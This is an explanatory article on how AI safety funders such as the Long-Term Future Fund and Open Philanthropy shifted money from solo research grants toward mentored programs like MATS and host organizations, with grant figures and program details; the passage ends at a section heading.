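# Why AI safety funders moved from solo research grants toward mentored programs and host organizations

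## What is a solo research grant, and why did funders make them?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Companies and universities pay for some of it, and charitable funders pay for much of the rest. From about 2018, some of these funders gave money directly to individuals, many of them early in their careers, who did research outside any organization. Much of the money for such people now goes through programs that match them with mentors, or through organizations that employ them or give them a place to work. Some grantmakers were already arguing for organizations in 2020, when they had no systematic record of what solo researchers had produced, so they were not responding to data showing that solo researchers were unproductive.

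### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many of the early grants. It was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. The best record of how the LTFF's managers thought is *Ask Us Anything!* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), a public question-and-answer session held in December 2020. The five managers, all volunteers, were Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Gleave was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, and Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a small organization that studies how AI is likely to develop. They were giving away about $1.5 million a year. The fund is now closing, as EA Funds announced in August 2026 in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

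Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to allocate around $1 billion during the year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. It makes career transition grants to individuals, which can cover graduate study, unpaid internships or independent study, according to *Career Development and Transition Funding*, though most of its funding does not go to people working alone. Open Philanthropy also committed $3.5 million to match other donors' gifts to the LTFF, and EA Funds reported that those donors had given enough to release the full amount by December 2023.

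### Three ways to support a researcher

A solo research grant is money a funder gives one person to do research without an employer or an assigned supervisor. A mentored program selects researchers for a fixed term, pairs them with experienced mentors and usually pays them. The best-known example is MATS, which takes early-career AI safety researchers for several weeks. A host organization employs researchers, or provides a desk, administrative support and colleagues to researchers funded by others.

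| | Solo research grant | Mentored program | Host organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A fixed sum for living and research costs | Usually a stipend | A salary, or a desk and services for people with their own funding |
| Supervision | None assigned | A mentor | A manager or senior colleague, if the researcher is on staff |
| Colleagues | Whomever the grantee finds | Other participants | Staff and other residents |
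| Length | As long as the money lasts | Weeks, with an extension for some | The length of the contract or stay |

Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant, from the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) round, was a fairly typical solo research grant. McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts and was looking for work as a researcher. She proposed to study questions in AI forecasting and strategy, starting with pilot tests of a few hours each to see which ideas were tractable. She was also looking for more senior researchers to work with or under.

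Habryka, who wrote up the grant, had looked at her research only briefly. He liked what he saw but said he recommended the money because of her situation, not her research. She had already earned trust in a small community, and he thought it took fewer resources to help such a person find the right place than to bring in a stranger. She also needed what he called runway, enough money to live on while she tried out different organizations. Without it, he argued, a researcher between jobs chases short-term income at the expense of learning and research. He said that if she came back in six months wanting to continue alone, he would read her work much more closely. She did, and the fund gave her another $40,000 that November, after Habryka had seen drafts and heard good reports from people who had worked with her (Habryka, 2019).

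The grant left McCaslin largely free. Apart from legal requirements, the fund's only condition was that grantees somehow spend the money on the project they had applied for. They had to file progress reports on their spending, but nobody had to meet them every week, tell them that a question was a dead end or read a draft. Grantees also handled their own paperwork. After staff said that many grantees simply paid tax on the grant, one grantee living in Brazil consulted a tax lawyer and learned that it was tax-exempt.

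Real grants do not always fit the definitions. Alex Turner received $30,000 in the same round while still a doctoral student, so that he could spend less time on paid teaching and more on safety research. Joe Collman's $10,000, later in 2019, was for a solo project with guidance from the researcher David Krueger. Three people working alone on basic concepts in AI safety received $30,000 each on the understanding that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an established safety organization, would judge the quality of their work. This arrangement provided some oversight but not supervision.

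John Salvatier, an independent researcher, had asked for money to hire Connor Flexman. Habryka, a fund manager, recommended a $20,000 solo grant to Flexman instead. He encouraged the two to keep working together but wanted Flexman to be able to move to other research if the collaboration did not suit him.

The April 2019 round also paid for early versions of the other two arrangements, mentored programs and host organizations. AI Safety Camp got $25,000. It put aspiring researchers into teams for several weeks of online work and a nine-day meeting, and outside experts helped refine the projects. Lucius Caviola got $50,000 toward a two-year position at Harvard with the psychologist Joshua Greene.

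### The early rounds

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began by funding organizations rather than individuals. In the grants reported in *July 2018* (2018), it and a sister fund together gave $917,000 to five organizations. A new team of managers then took over, and its first round, described in *November 2018* (2018), came to only $95,500. Slightly less than half of that went to small projects: a summer school, a forecasting community and a one-day meeting.

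The managers were struck by the demand from small projects. More than 50 had applied in a very short window, and the managers would have been interested in giving them about $250,000. They guessed that small projects could use roughly $800,000 a year. If small projects received 40% of the fund's grant money and established organizations received the other 60%, the fund could sensibly give away about $2 million a year.

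An unexpected donation of about $715,000 made the April 2019 round much larger. The fund distributed $875,150 to 21 recipients, and three organizations received $250,000 of that. The rest went to individuals, many of whom were running events, making videos or building software. Going by the descriptions, only six grants, worth $160,000 or a little under a fifth of the money, paid for one person's own research or study in AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round distributed a further $415,697 among 13 grantees. The solo share was higher in November 2019, when five AI safety researchers received $153,000 out of $466,000. One of them, the mathematician Vojtěch Kovařík, got $43,000 to spend a year moving into the field.

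Grants to individuals differ from solo research grants enough to matter when measuring a shift from one arrangement to another.

### Why pay individuals?

In November 2020, someone at the question-and-answer session asked why all but one of the grants in the LTFF's latest round had gone to individuals. Habryka, speaking only for himself, mostly described what other funders did not do. He said Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many private donors disliked giving to individuals or very young organizations because they could not deduct the gifts from their taxes. The LTFF's parent organization had built a way around the tax problem, and the fund's managers knew enough people to get references on unknown applicants quickly. The fund's September 2020 grant report had given much the same explanation for concentrating on individuals and small projects (Long-Term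 Future Fund, 2020).

This argument is about where an extra dollar would make the most difference given what other donors already fund, so it doesn't depend on people doing better research alone. Habryka said that without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of this kind of work, much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organizations.

The fund's own limits also favored small grants. Habryka did not think the managers could properly judge an organization spending $1 million a year, or even half that. Supporting three organizations at $500,000 each would have used up almost the whole budget. Small grants suited a part-time committee with a light application process. One manager estimated that an application should take one to four hours to write.

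Habryka also thought that people could do much of the intellectual work on humanity's long-run future alone or in very small teams, as academics on grants often do. When researchers are unsure which direction is right, it makes sense for many people to explore many directions, and they could publish and get comments on online forums.

Two further arguments concerned the applicants. Gleave pointed out that employers are reasonably averse to risk. Firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time, so employers often don't hire someone who might turn out either excellent or bad. A grant lets that person build up a body of work to show a later employer. Bergal saw grants as a cheap test with a large potential payoff. If a fund pays a smart person to try AI safety for a few months and the person turns out to be good, the result could be a whole career of research. She therefore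 set a lower bar for such tests than for research proposals from people she already knew. Her argument works even if most of the people tested never produce anything important, which matters when judging solo grantees by their average output.

### Gleave's bridge

Gleave began his explanation of grants to individuals with the shortage of places at organizations. Interest in the long-run future had grown enormously over the previous decade, and many talented people wanted to work on it, but organizations had limited room and mentorship. He thought that most AI safety organizations could grow by only about 10–30% a year while still mentoring people adequately. A larger pool of applicants would help them choose better people but would not necessarily lead them to hire more.

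But if organizations sustained that kind of growth, Gleave expected it to eventually outpace growth in the supply of people. His median guess was that this would take three to seven years, or until some time between late 2023 and late 2027. In the meantime, grants to individuals would give talented people room to develop, and perhaps to start organizations of their own. He therefore expected the share of the fund's grants going to individuals to decline.

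A simple model with invented numbers, which is not his own, shows how the argument works. Suppose safety organizations have 100 research posts and 150 people are good enough to fill one. The number of posts grows by 20% a year, the middle of Gleave's range, and the number of qualified people grows by 10%.

| Year | Posts | Qualified people | People without a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
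| 1 | 120 | 165 | 45 |
| 2 | 144 | 182 | 38 |
| 3 | 173 | 200 | 27 |
| 4 | 207 | 220 | 13 |
| 5 | 249 | 242 | 0 |

The gap closes during the fifth year. Until then, the field would hire anyone without a post if it had room, and a solo grant keeps that person working. Supporting the first 50 people at Kovařík's rate of $43,000 a year would cost $2.15 million, more than the LTFF was giving away in total.

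Whether the gap closes depends on how fast posts grow relative to the pool, and Gleave gave no figure for the pool. If the pool grows by 10% a year and posts grow by 30%, the gap closes in about two and a half years. If both grow by 10%, it never closes, and about 80 people have no post after five years. If posts grow by 20% and the pool by 25%, the gap keeps widening, and more than 200 people are waiting after five years. The day before the question-and-answer session opened, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) reported that applications in its November round had tripled since the previous round and that high-quality applications had doubled. The managers attributed this largely to better outreach, so it is weak evidence about how fast the field was growing, but it gives little reason to think the pool would soon stop outgrowing the available posts.

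Complaints about a shortage of organizations continued into 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) introduced the LTFF's successor as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money was coming and that the field had too few organizations to use it. Lundin described a shortage of places to send money and Gleave a shortage of places to put people, but both shortages arise because organizations grow more slowly than the supply of money or people.

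### Learning research by apprenticeship

Gleave argued that a safety organization with money and applicants would still be unable to double in size every year, because people learn research by apprenticeship. The only successful ways of teaching it he had seen were doctorates, residency programs, work in a team of more experienced researchers, and the like, all of which take up the time of someone who already knows how to do research. Organizations could save some of that time, for instance by having juniors advise one another, but he doubted that such measures would more than double the growth rate. Technology startups grow faster because they hire people who can already program.

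One participant in the session objected that other kinds of organization, such as ones built around engineering or marketing, might scale better. Gleave agreed that possible growth rates vary a lot between fields, but held that new research fields are especially hard to grow. For most additional junior people, he preferred a well-mentored doctorate in any area of AI, followed by a move to safety work, over a solo grant or a place at a safety organization. This route would delay their safety work by three to five years.

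The apprenticeship claim is in tension with the idea of solo grants as a bridge to being hired. If people learn research mainly from other researchers, a solo grant pays for someone's time but doesn't provide what they most need. Gleave seems to have recognized this. He was happy to fund people who fell just short of the hiring bar and seemed likely to clear it within a few years, but he was hesitant about a large fraction of the field working independently for the long term. If organizations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. Bergal also named mentorship and organizational capacity as the bottleneck, and knew of no good remedy except funding very good people to start organizations and become mentors. A funder who accepts these premises has a reason to pay for mentoring directly, whether or not solo grantees are doing well.

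### The high bar, and the managers who disagreed

Before funding long-term independent work, Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organization would be a good fit for the applicant. When the fund gave Collman a further $25,000 in September 2020, Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for independent research because he believed most people were more productive at a research organization. Collman met it because he had made progress alone and had begun collaborating with Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI.

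Other managers were keener, and Gleave reported that some of them thought independent researchers tended to be *more* productive, because academic and industry labs reward the wrong things. In the September 2020 report, Habryka wrote that he had several times spoken to authors who, to get through peer review, had removed their papers' most important contributions to AI safety or added needless simulations with predictable results. A researcher who lives on a grant and posts work to a forum doesn't face that pressure.

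Bergal was more willing than Gleave to back independent research as such. A participant had argued that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence about whether a person could do the work. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason for her enthusiasm about independent research. Gleave largely accepted the point about competition. He had seen extremely talented people turned down for AI doctorates who, he was sure, would have received offers a few years earlier. But he took this as a reason to give someone a temporary grant.

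The same participant argued that independent research can clearly work, because the founders of the existing safety organizations had no safety mentors themselves. Their success shows that it can work but not how often, because nobody had counted the people who started out alone at the same time and failed. Gleave said that he would become more excited about long-term independent work if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers, and that he would love to be proven wrong.

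None of the managers could point to results that settled the matter. The fund examined a grantee's past work in detail only when the grantee applied for renewal. Otherwise it reviewed past grants informally, focusing on those that had been controversial or had seemed to go especially well or badly. Many grants were too small to justify evaluating each one. The managers scored applications from −5 to +5, with 2.5 as the threshold for funding, but they did not formally forecast what a grant would achieve or check afterward whether it had. Gleave called his belief that most independent researchers were less productive a "hunch", and he said he wanted to better understand the trade-off between independent and established researchers.

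## How much money has moved from individuals to programs and organizations?

Programs and organizations now receive far more AI safety money than individuals do, mainly because nearly all of the new money went to them. Funding for individuals seems to have fallen, but by a few million dollars a year, while other funding grew by hundreds of millions. No funder publishes yearly figures for solo research grants, so the best evidence is a list of grants that the LTFF published in 2024, together with scattered totals from Open Philanthropy.

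### What the LTFF paid for

From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each. In 2020, the fund was giving away about a sixth of that total per year. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out over a period that ended in April 2023. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count many grants twice.

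Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the fund made 141 grants and paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months from May 2023 to March 2024. That was about a third less per month than before. Applications arrived at about the same rate, but the fund accepted about 19% of them, down from roughly 30%. Because donations were short, the managers had raised the score an application needed from 2.0 before November 2022 to 2.5, and then to 2.9 in the middle of 2023.

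A higher bar cuts grants to everyone, so the smaller total does not show whether the fund turned away from individuals. For that, the grants have to be split by type. Zhang and colleagues listed 128 of them with an amount and a short description. The other 13 grantees, who received $529,819 between them, had asked for no public report. Going by the descriptions, the listed grants divide roughly like this:

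| What the grant paid for | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research or study by one person or a pair, with no program, supervisor or host named | 53 | $1.79 million | 36% |
| Individuals with a named supervisor, university or host | 17 | $0.59 million | 12% |
| Individuals whose work came out of MATS or AI Safety Camp | 18 | $0.49 million | 10% |
| Organizations | 15 | $1.03 million | 21% |
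| Everything else, such as biosecurity, videos, meetups and travel | 25 | $1.05 million | 21% |

(The listed grants come to about $4.95 million. Adding the 13 unreported ones brings the total to about $5.48 million, slightly more than the fund said it had paid out.)

Solo work was the largest category, and its share was no lower than in the April and November 2019 rounds. The average solo grant was about $34,000. The largest, $200,000, paid for a year of John Wentworth's theoretical research.

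Some of these classifications are debatable. Logan Smith's $40,000 grant counts as solo, but the fund's grant to Hoagy Cunningham for the same interpretability project counts under MATS because its description mentions MATS. The $50,000 grant to AI Safety Support Ltd. counts as a grant to an organization, though it covered the stipend and expenses of one researcher, Jay Bailey. Mistakes of this size don't matter much, because more than a third of the solo money would have to move to the MATS and AI Safety Camp row for the two totals to be equal.

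The LTFF's 16 grants connected to MATS, worth about $477,000, are hard to classify as support for either individuals or programs, because they paid individuals to do or continue research that had begun in a program. The same person could benefit first from the program and then from a grant. MATS had also become a standard of comparison for other applicants. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with tuition for a master's degree at Stanford, the fund's managers compared him with MATS graduates who were near the funding bar. They thought he was more self-motivated than the median graduate and better at coming up with strategic directions, but that he might get less mentoring relevant to alignment than someone on a MATS extension. They gave him $40,680.

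In 2023 someone asked the LTFF whether three people who individually fell short of the fund's bar would do better by applying as a research group. A member of the fund, speaking personally, thought this unlikely unless the group brought something specific, such as better mentors or evidence that its members kept one another on track. The member also did not think the fund was biased toward groups, and guessed that its decisions leaned slightly against them. The grant list is consistent with that answer but can't confirm it, because it leaves out rejected applicants.

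The record after March 2024 is thinner. In its call for applications in early 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund still named independent researchers among those it frequently funded. But according to a comment on that announcement, the fund's application page excluded grants ending after August 31, 2025, so a project starting in April could be funded for five months at most. EA Funds was then merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organization that supports the effective altruism movement. EA Funds' *April to June 2025* (2025) describes a pause in processing new grant recommendations in June and July. These limits applied to organizations as well as individuals, so a low number of solo grants in 2025 would not show that the fund's managers had changed their minds about solo research.

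### Open Philanthropy's money for individuals

Open Philanthropy reported its career transition grants as a running total. In November 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, put the total since 2022 at $6,412,496. Its June 2025 update, *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, put the total at $7,486,651. The increase of about $1.07 million works out to about $1.8 million a year, compared with about $2.2 million a year before. A few late entries could explain the difference.

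These grants pay for degrees and internships as well as solo research, and go to people working on any global catastrophic risk, including pandemics. The total also leaves out some of the money that individuals received, such as a $19,231 grant that Open Philanthropy made directly to Adam Jermyn for independent alignment research, according to its *Adam Jermyn — Independent AI Alignment Research*.

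A much larger omission is a set of early-career scholarships from February 2022, worth about $4.83 million over two years, which Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future — Scholarship Support (2022)* lists separately. If Open Philanthropy spent both sums evenly, its direct support for individuals was around $4.6 million a year in 2022 and 2023 and later fell by more than half, although the career transition grants alone barely fell.

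Open Philanthropy also supported individuals indirectly through the LTFF. As of 2023, it had historically provided about 40% of the LTFF's money. At that share, about $3.6 million of the $9.1 million that the LTFF awarded in 2022–2023 would have come from Open Philanthropy, more than it spent on career transition grants in an average year. The actual amount may have been different.

### The growth of programs and organizations

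Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS grew quickly. An early Open Philanthropy grant gave $457,380 to the AI company Conjecture to support its collaboration with the program. After a round of support in June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave another $2,641,368 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit. Four entries for 2024 add up to about $7.1 million:

- $2,381,609 in May, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*
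- $3,382,029 in June, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*
- $709,567 in October, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026)
- $660,000 in December for participants' research costs, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*

MATS received more in one year than Open Philanthropy's career transition grants had paid out in nearly three years. Not all of that money reached researchers as income, because MATS's grants also pay for talks, workshops and mentoring. By the time MATS was raising money for 2026, it was supporting 100 fellows twice a year. Ryan Kidd, speaking for the program, described it as well funded by Coefficient Giving.

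Smaller programs and host organizations also grew. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research center that houses safety researchers, received about $739,000 from Open Philanthropy in one grant and then $1,647,005 in 2025. PIBBSS, which runs a summer fellowship, received $103,822 from the LTFF in March 2024 toward a year of its programs. In April 2025 it received $1,686,290 from Open Philanthropy for that year's fellowship.

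Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists that grant among ten consecutive grants from March to June 2025. All ten went to organizations and totaled $37.1 million, but $25.6 million of that went to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Only three of the ten were for fellowships, and those came to about $2.3 million, or 6% of the total. Money for "programs" therefore includes a lot that doesn't fund mentored research.

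The same caution applies to the biggest figure for this kind of work. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which funds bringing people into the field and training them, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Asya Bergal, the former LTFF manager, who now works on the team. She named MATS and LISA among its biggest grantees, along with BlueDot, CEA, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. Some of these employ or train researchers. Others run conferences or advise people on careers, which isn't an alternative to a solo research grant.

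Some grants to organizations support independent researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to FAR AI, a research nonprofit, to pay the expenses of several alignment projects by researchers mentored by Ethan Perez. Open Philanthropy called these researchers independent, even though they had a mentor and FAR AI handled the money. A count by recipient puts all $2.4 million under organizations.

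### Resolution and the very large grants

The largest sums go to organizations that employ researchers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three.

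Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of July 10, a month after Resolution was established. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution plans to pass on a small, unspecified part of the base grant to alignment research elsewhere and to shared services that the field relies on.

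The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, and Lundin puts their total at just under $35 million. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times that. Resolution wants experienced theorists, engineers and operations staff, and a good part of its budget is for computing. Someone asking for $30,000 to try out AI safety research for six months was not competing for that money, so the size of the grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving took money away from people like the LTFF's grantees.

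### A smaller share and a smaller amount

These figures cover different lengths of time and pay for different things:

| Money | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF grants | May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.4 million | Individuals and organizations, mostly in AI safety |
| Open Philanthropy career transition grants | 2022 to June 2025 | $7.5 million | Individuals' study, exploration and career moves |
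| Open Philanthropy grants for MATS | 2024 | At least $7.1 million | One mentored program |
| Capacity-building team | 2025 | Over $150 million | Programs, courses, events, advice and some grants to individuals |
| Resolution | Committed in 2026 | Up to $160 million | Salaries, computing and other costs of one organization |

Dividing one row by another would not give the share that goes to solo researchers. The capacity-building team's total probably includes career transition grants, so those two rows overlap.

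The share of funding going to individuals could have fallen sharply even if the total amount they received stayed the same. For example, if Coefficient Giving had spent $2 million a year on individuals, that would be 1.2% of its AI safety commitments in 2024, 0.6% in 2025 and 0.2% in 2026, because those commitments grew sixfold.

The evidence that the amount of solo funding fell is weaker. The LTFF's spending dropped by about a third after early 2023, so if the share going to solo researchers held steady, their funding also fell by about a third. Open Philanthropy's direct support fell too, if the 2022 scholarships are included. A researcher applying for a solo grant in late 2023 would have noticed a drop in the amount, whatever was happening to the share. By contrast, the huge grants of 2026 could reduce the solo share to almost nothing without making solo grants harder to get.

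The LTFF's figures show a squeeze on individuals in 2023, while most of the growth in Coefficient Giving's spending came in 2025 and 2026. If there had been a single transfer of money from individuals to programs and organizations, the fall and the rise would have come at about the same time.

### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy did not restrict its technical funding to established organizations. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, and more if the applications were good enough. It invited people who had barely thought about the topics to apply, starting with a 300-word expression of interest due by April 15, 2025.

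Applicants could ask for several kinds of support:

- research expenses, such as access to AI models
- a single project lasting six months to two years, including salaries for the applicant and any collaborators
- start-up money for a new academic lab
- general support for an existing research nonprofit
- money to start a new research organization, or a new team at an existing one

Under these terms, a researcher without an employer could ask for a salary to carry out one project. Founders of new organizations faced a higher bar and more checks than other applicants, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for institutions.

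Still, the call suited different applicants from the typical LTFF grantee. Its grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million, but 41 of the 53 solo grants on the LTFF's 2023–2024 list were below $50,000. Open Philanthropy suggested that individuals who wanted to build a career in these areas might be a better fit for its career transition funding. The terms show who could apply, but not how much of the $40 million went to individuals, university labs or nonprofits.

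### The closing of the LTFF and its successor

The LTFF's outgoing lead explained why the fund was closing in the EA Funds announcement of August 2026, but stressed that the other managers might not agree with every point. There were many more funders than in 2017, including some with large programs for technical research and career transition grants. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. For example, Oliver Habryka had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose projects together.

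The lead also doubted that the field's greatest need was more time spent evaluating grants. A full-time grantmaker can review many small applications but spends little time building organizations or doing technical work, which makes it hard to form deep views about what is important and overlooked. The LTFF had relied on people who did that work themselves and made grants on the side.

The last reason was that CEA was legally responsible for the grants. Some of the grants the lead found most exciting were legally awkward, including those to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy advocacy. These took up a disproportionate amount of time and created too much risk for CEA relative to other grants. Over time, the lead had begun to adjust which grants to consider to fit what CEA could comfortably handle. The lead thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but did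 not want to keep making it personally.

Poor results from solo researchers were not among the reasons, and the managers did not intend to stop funding individuals with the remaining money. They planned to give about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. That round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several funders, and individuals could receive grants. EA Funds transferred almost all LTFF applications to the round if the applicants had agreed to share them.

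The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, was seed money for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day. The fund has a new name because the lead thought that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. It focuses on AI and has full-time staff led by Lowe Lundin. CEA is also trying to make the legally awkward grants easier to process.

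Lundin wants the new fund to help start organizations. In Lundin's view, the field already has plenty of ways to find and train people, including research programs and grants for individuals to build their skills. But it lacks support for founders, who often face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small.

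Individuals can still apply to the fund at any time, without an introduction. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and the fund expects few above $300,000. Lundin started with about $1 million and was trying to raise several times more. That starting amount was less than a fifth of what the LTFF paid out in the eleven months to March 2024.

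## How does a mentored program such as MATS support its researchers?

MATS participants get money to live on while they do research, as they would from a solo research grant, plus a mentor, a research manager, an office and housing. For much of the program's history, participants who wanted to stay beyond the first ten weeks had to fund their places by winning individual grants, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS now arranges that money itself, so part of the shift from individuals to programs is a change in how money reaches similar people.

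The program started in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. The program used to call its participants scholars and now calls them fellows.

### Getting in

Applications for the Winter 2027 program, which runs from January 19 to April 10, were due by September 6, 2026. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants first choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as theory, biosecurity or policy. MATS (2026) told applicants that the general form took most people one to two hours in an earlier round. Those who pass this stage apply to streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. Depending on the stream, they may face interviews, coding tests, work tests and reference checks. The streams then rank the candidates,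 the candidates rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to decide on one offer per person.

MATS picks mentors first and then selects participants to the mentors' specifications, because it believes mentors can best judge who can contribute to their projects. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or about 15%, with rates for individual mentors ranging from 2.6% to 33%. Of those accepted, 40% had a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Neel Nanda, who mentors in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), saw candidates work for a month before choosing among them, which no LTFF manager did before deciding on a grant. He took 30 people through remote training that ended in a research sprint, done in pairs, and kept 10 of them, mainly based on the sprint.

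MATS screens applicants this heavily because it considers mentors' time its scarcest resource. It would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Bergal argued for solo grants on the grounds that a few months of living costs were cheap enough for a fund to afford many disappointments, but at MATS a disappointment also uses up a mentor's time.

MATS asked the same cohort what they would most likely have done that winter without the program. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, so for them the program replaced solo research, at least by their own guess. Another 13% said independent research with a mentor, and others said they would have worked at technology companies or taken classes.

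### The main program

Fellows in the Winter 2027 program receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the twelve weeks. MATS also covers travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners, and offers a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical research. It tells fellows to treat the stipend for tax purposes as a private grant to an individual for independent research and participation in a seminar program.

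Before the winter of 2023–24, MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 after surveying alumni. The average respondent would have taken part for $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have done it for free. MATS noted that the survey missed people who had stayed away because the pay was too low. The cut made room for about 18 more participants.

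Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus contact by text. In the 2023–24 cohort, the median was two hours a week and the average was three, but experiences varied a lot. One participant's mentor read updates daily and helped write the paper. Another did the project largely alone, with some help from people other than the mentor, and toward the end had one call of 20 to 30 minutes a week, mostly to report progress.

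Research managers fill some of these gaps. MATS tried out the role in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, who had mentored several alignment projects that Open Philanthropy funded through FAR AI. Each week a staff member asked each of his participants about their progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then wrote him a report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value he got from his own individual check-ins, and MATS extended the arrangement to most mentors.

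The median participant estimated that research management had raised what they accomplished by 10%, and would have accepted a $1,000 grant instead. The median mentor valued it at $3,000. These answers are better evidence that people liked the service than of how much it added, because the questions were hypothetical and were asked at the end of a program that most respondents had enjoyed.

Halfway through, every participant in that cohort had to write a Research Plan describing a way AI could cause harm, how research might reduce the danger, and a project for doing so. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans. At the end, participants presented their work to other researchers at a symposium, originally in ten-minute talks and more recently with posters.

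### When the extension required a grant

Ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a research project, so MATS offers an extension. MATS found that nearly all of the participants who stayed on in 2024 did so because their work had just started to gain momentum and was far from publishable. During the extension, the program becomes hard to distinguish from a solo research grant.

SERI MATS initially offered to keep funding promising scholars after two months, at their mentors' discretion, according to its *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*. That October, Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture to provide office space and operations for an extension in London, as described in *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022). It then gave $245,000 for the next cohort's extension, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023). Under the later terms in MATS's *Program Overview*, scholars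 who had received LTFF money could continue, subject to a review by their mentors, so getting into the extension depended partly on a decision made outside MATS.

MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the summer of 2024 gives the fullest account of how scholars continued into the program's extension. A scholar who wanted to continue had to submit a grant application midway through the program. The grant had to cover daily expenses, housing, office rent and computing. The Research Plan served as a draft of the proposal, and in the previous cohort Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, had run a workshop on how the fund made decisions. The funder would probably ask the scholar's mentor for an endorsement and would usually defer to it. MATS's executives also had to approve, and they too consulted the mentor. During the extension, the scholar was accountable to the outside funder for progress.

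For the extension that began in April 2024, 50 scholars applied and MATS accepted 36. It considered mentors' endorsements, grades on the Research Plans and whether the scholar had secured outside funding. About 16 worked from LISA, the research center in London, which billed them individually for their desks, and they paid from the funding they had each found. Someone who read only a funder's list of grants could easily have mistaken them for solo researchers.

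MATS valued the outside grant as an external evaluation of the scholar's research. This check was weaker than it looked, because the funders usually deferred to the same mentors whose endorsements MATS was already using. The arrangement was also hard on participants. Over the winter 2023–24 program, scholars came to see mentorship and finding collaborators as smaller obstacles to a career in the field, but funding as a bigger one.

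In early 2025, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that, on average, 81% of alumni who applied had received an LTFF or Open Philanthropy grant for independent research after the program, or an equivalent contract with an AI lab. The LTFF's general acceptance rate was much lower, at 19% to 30%.

Kidd's 81% figure measures how often funders and labs said yes when MATS alumni asked for grants or contract work. It combines the two and excludes alumni who didn't ask. The figure shows that funders were willing to pay most of the individuals a trusted program sent them, even while they were supposedly turning away from individuals. It doesn't measure the quality of the research that followed, because the decision came first. The gap between 81% and the LTFF's general rate also doesn't show how much mentoring added, because mentors had already picked these people from a large pool and then helped decide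 whether they got the grant.

### MATS takes over the money

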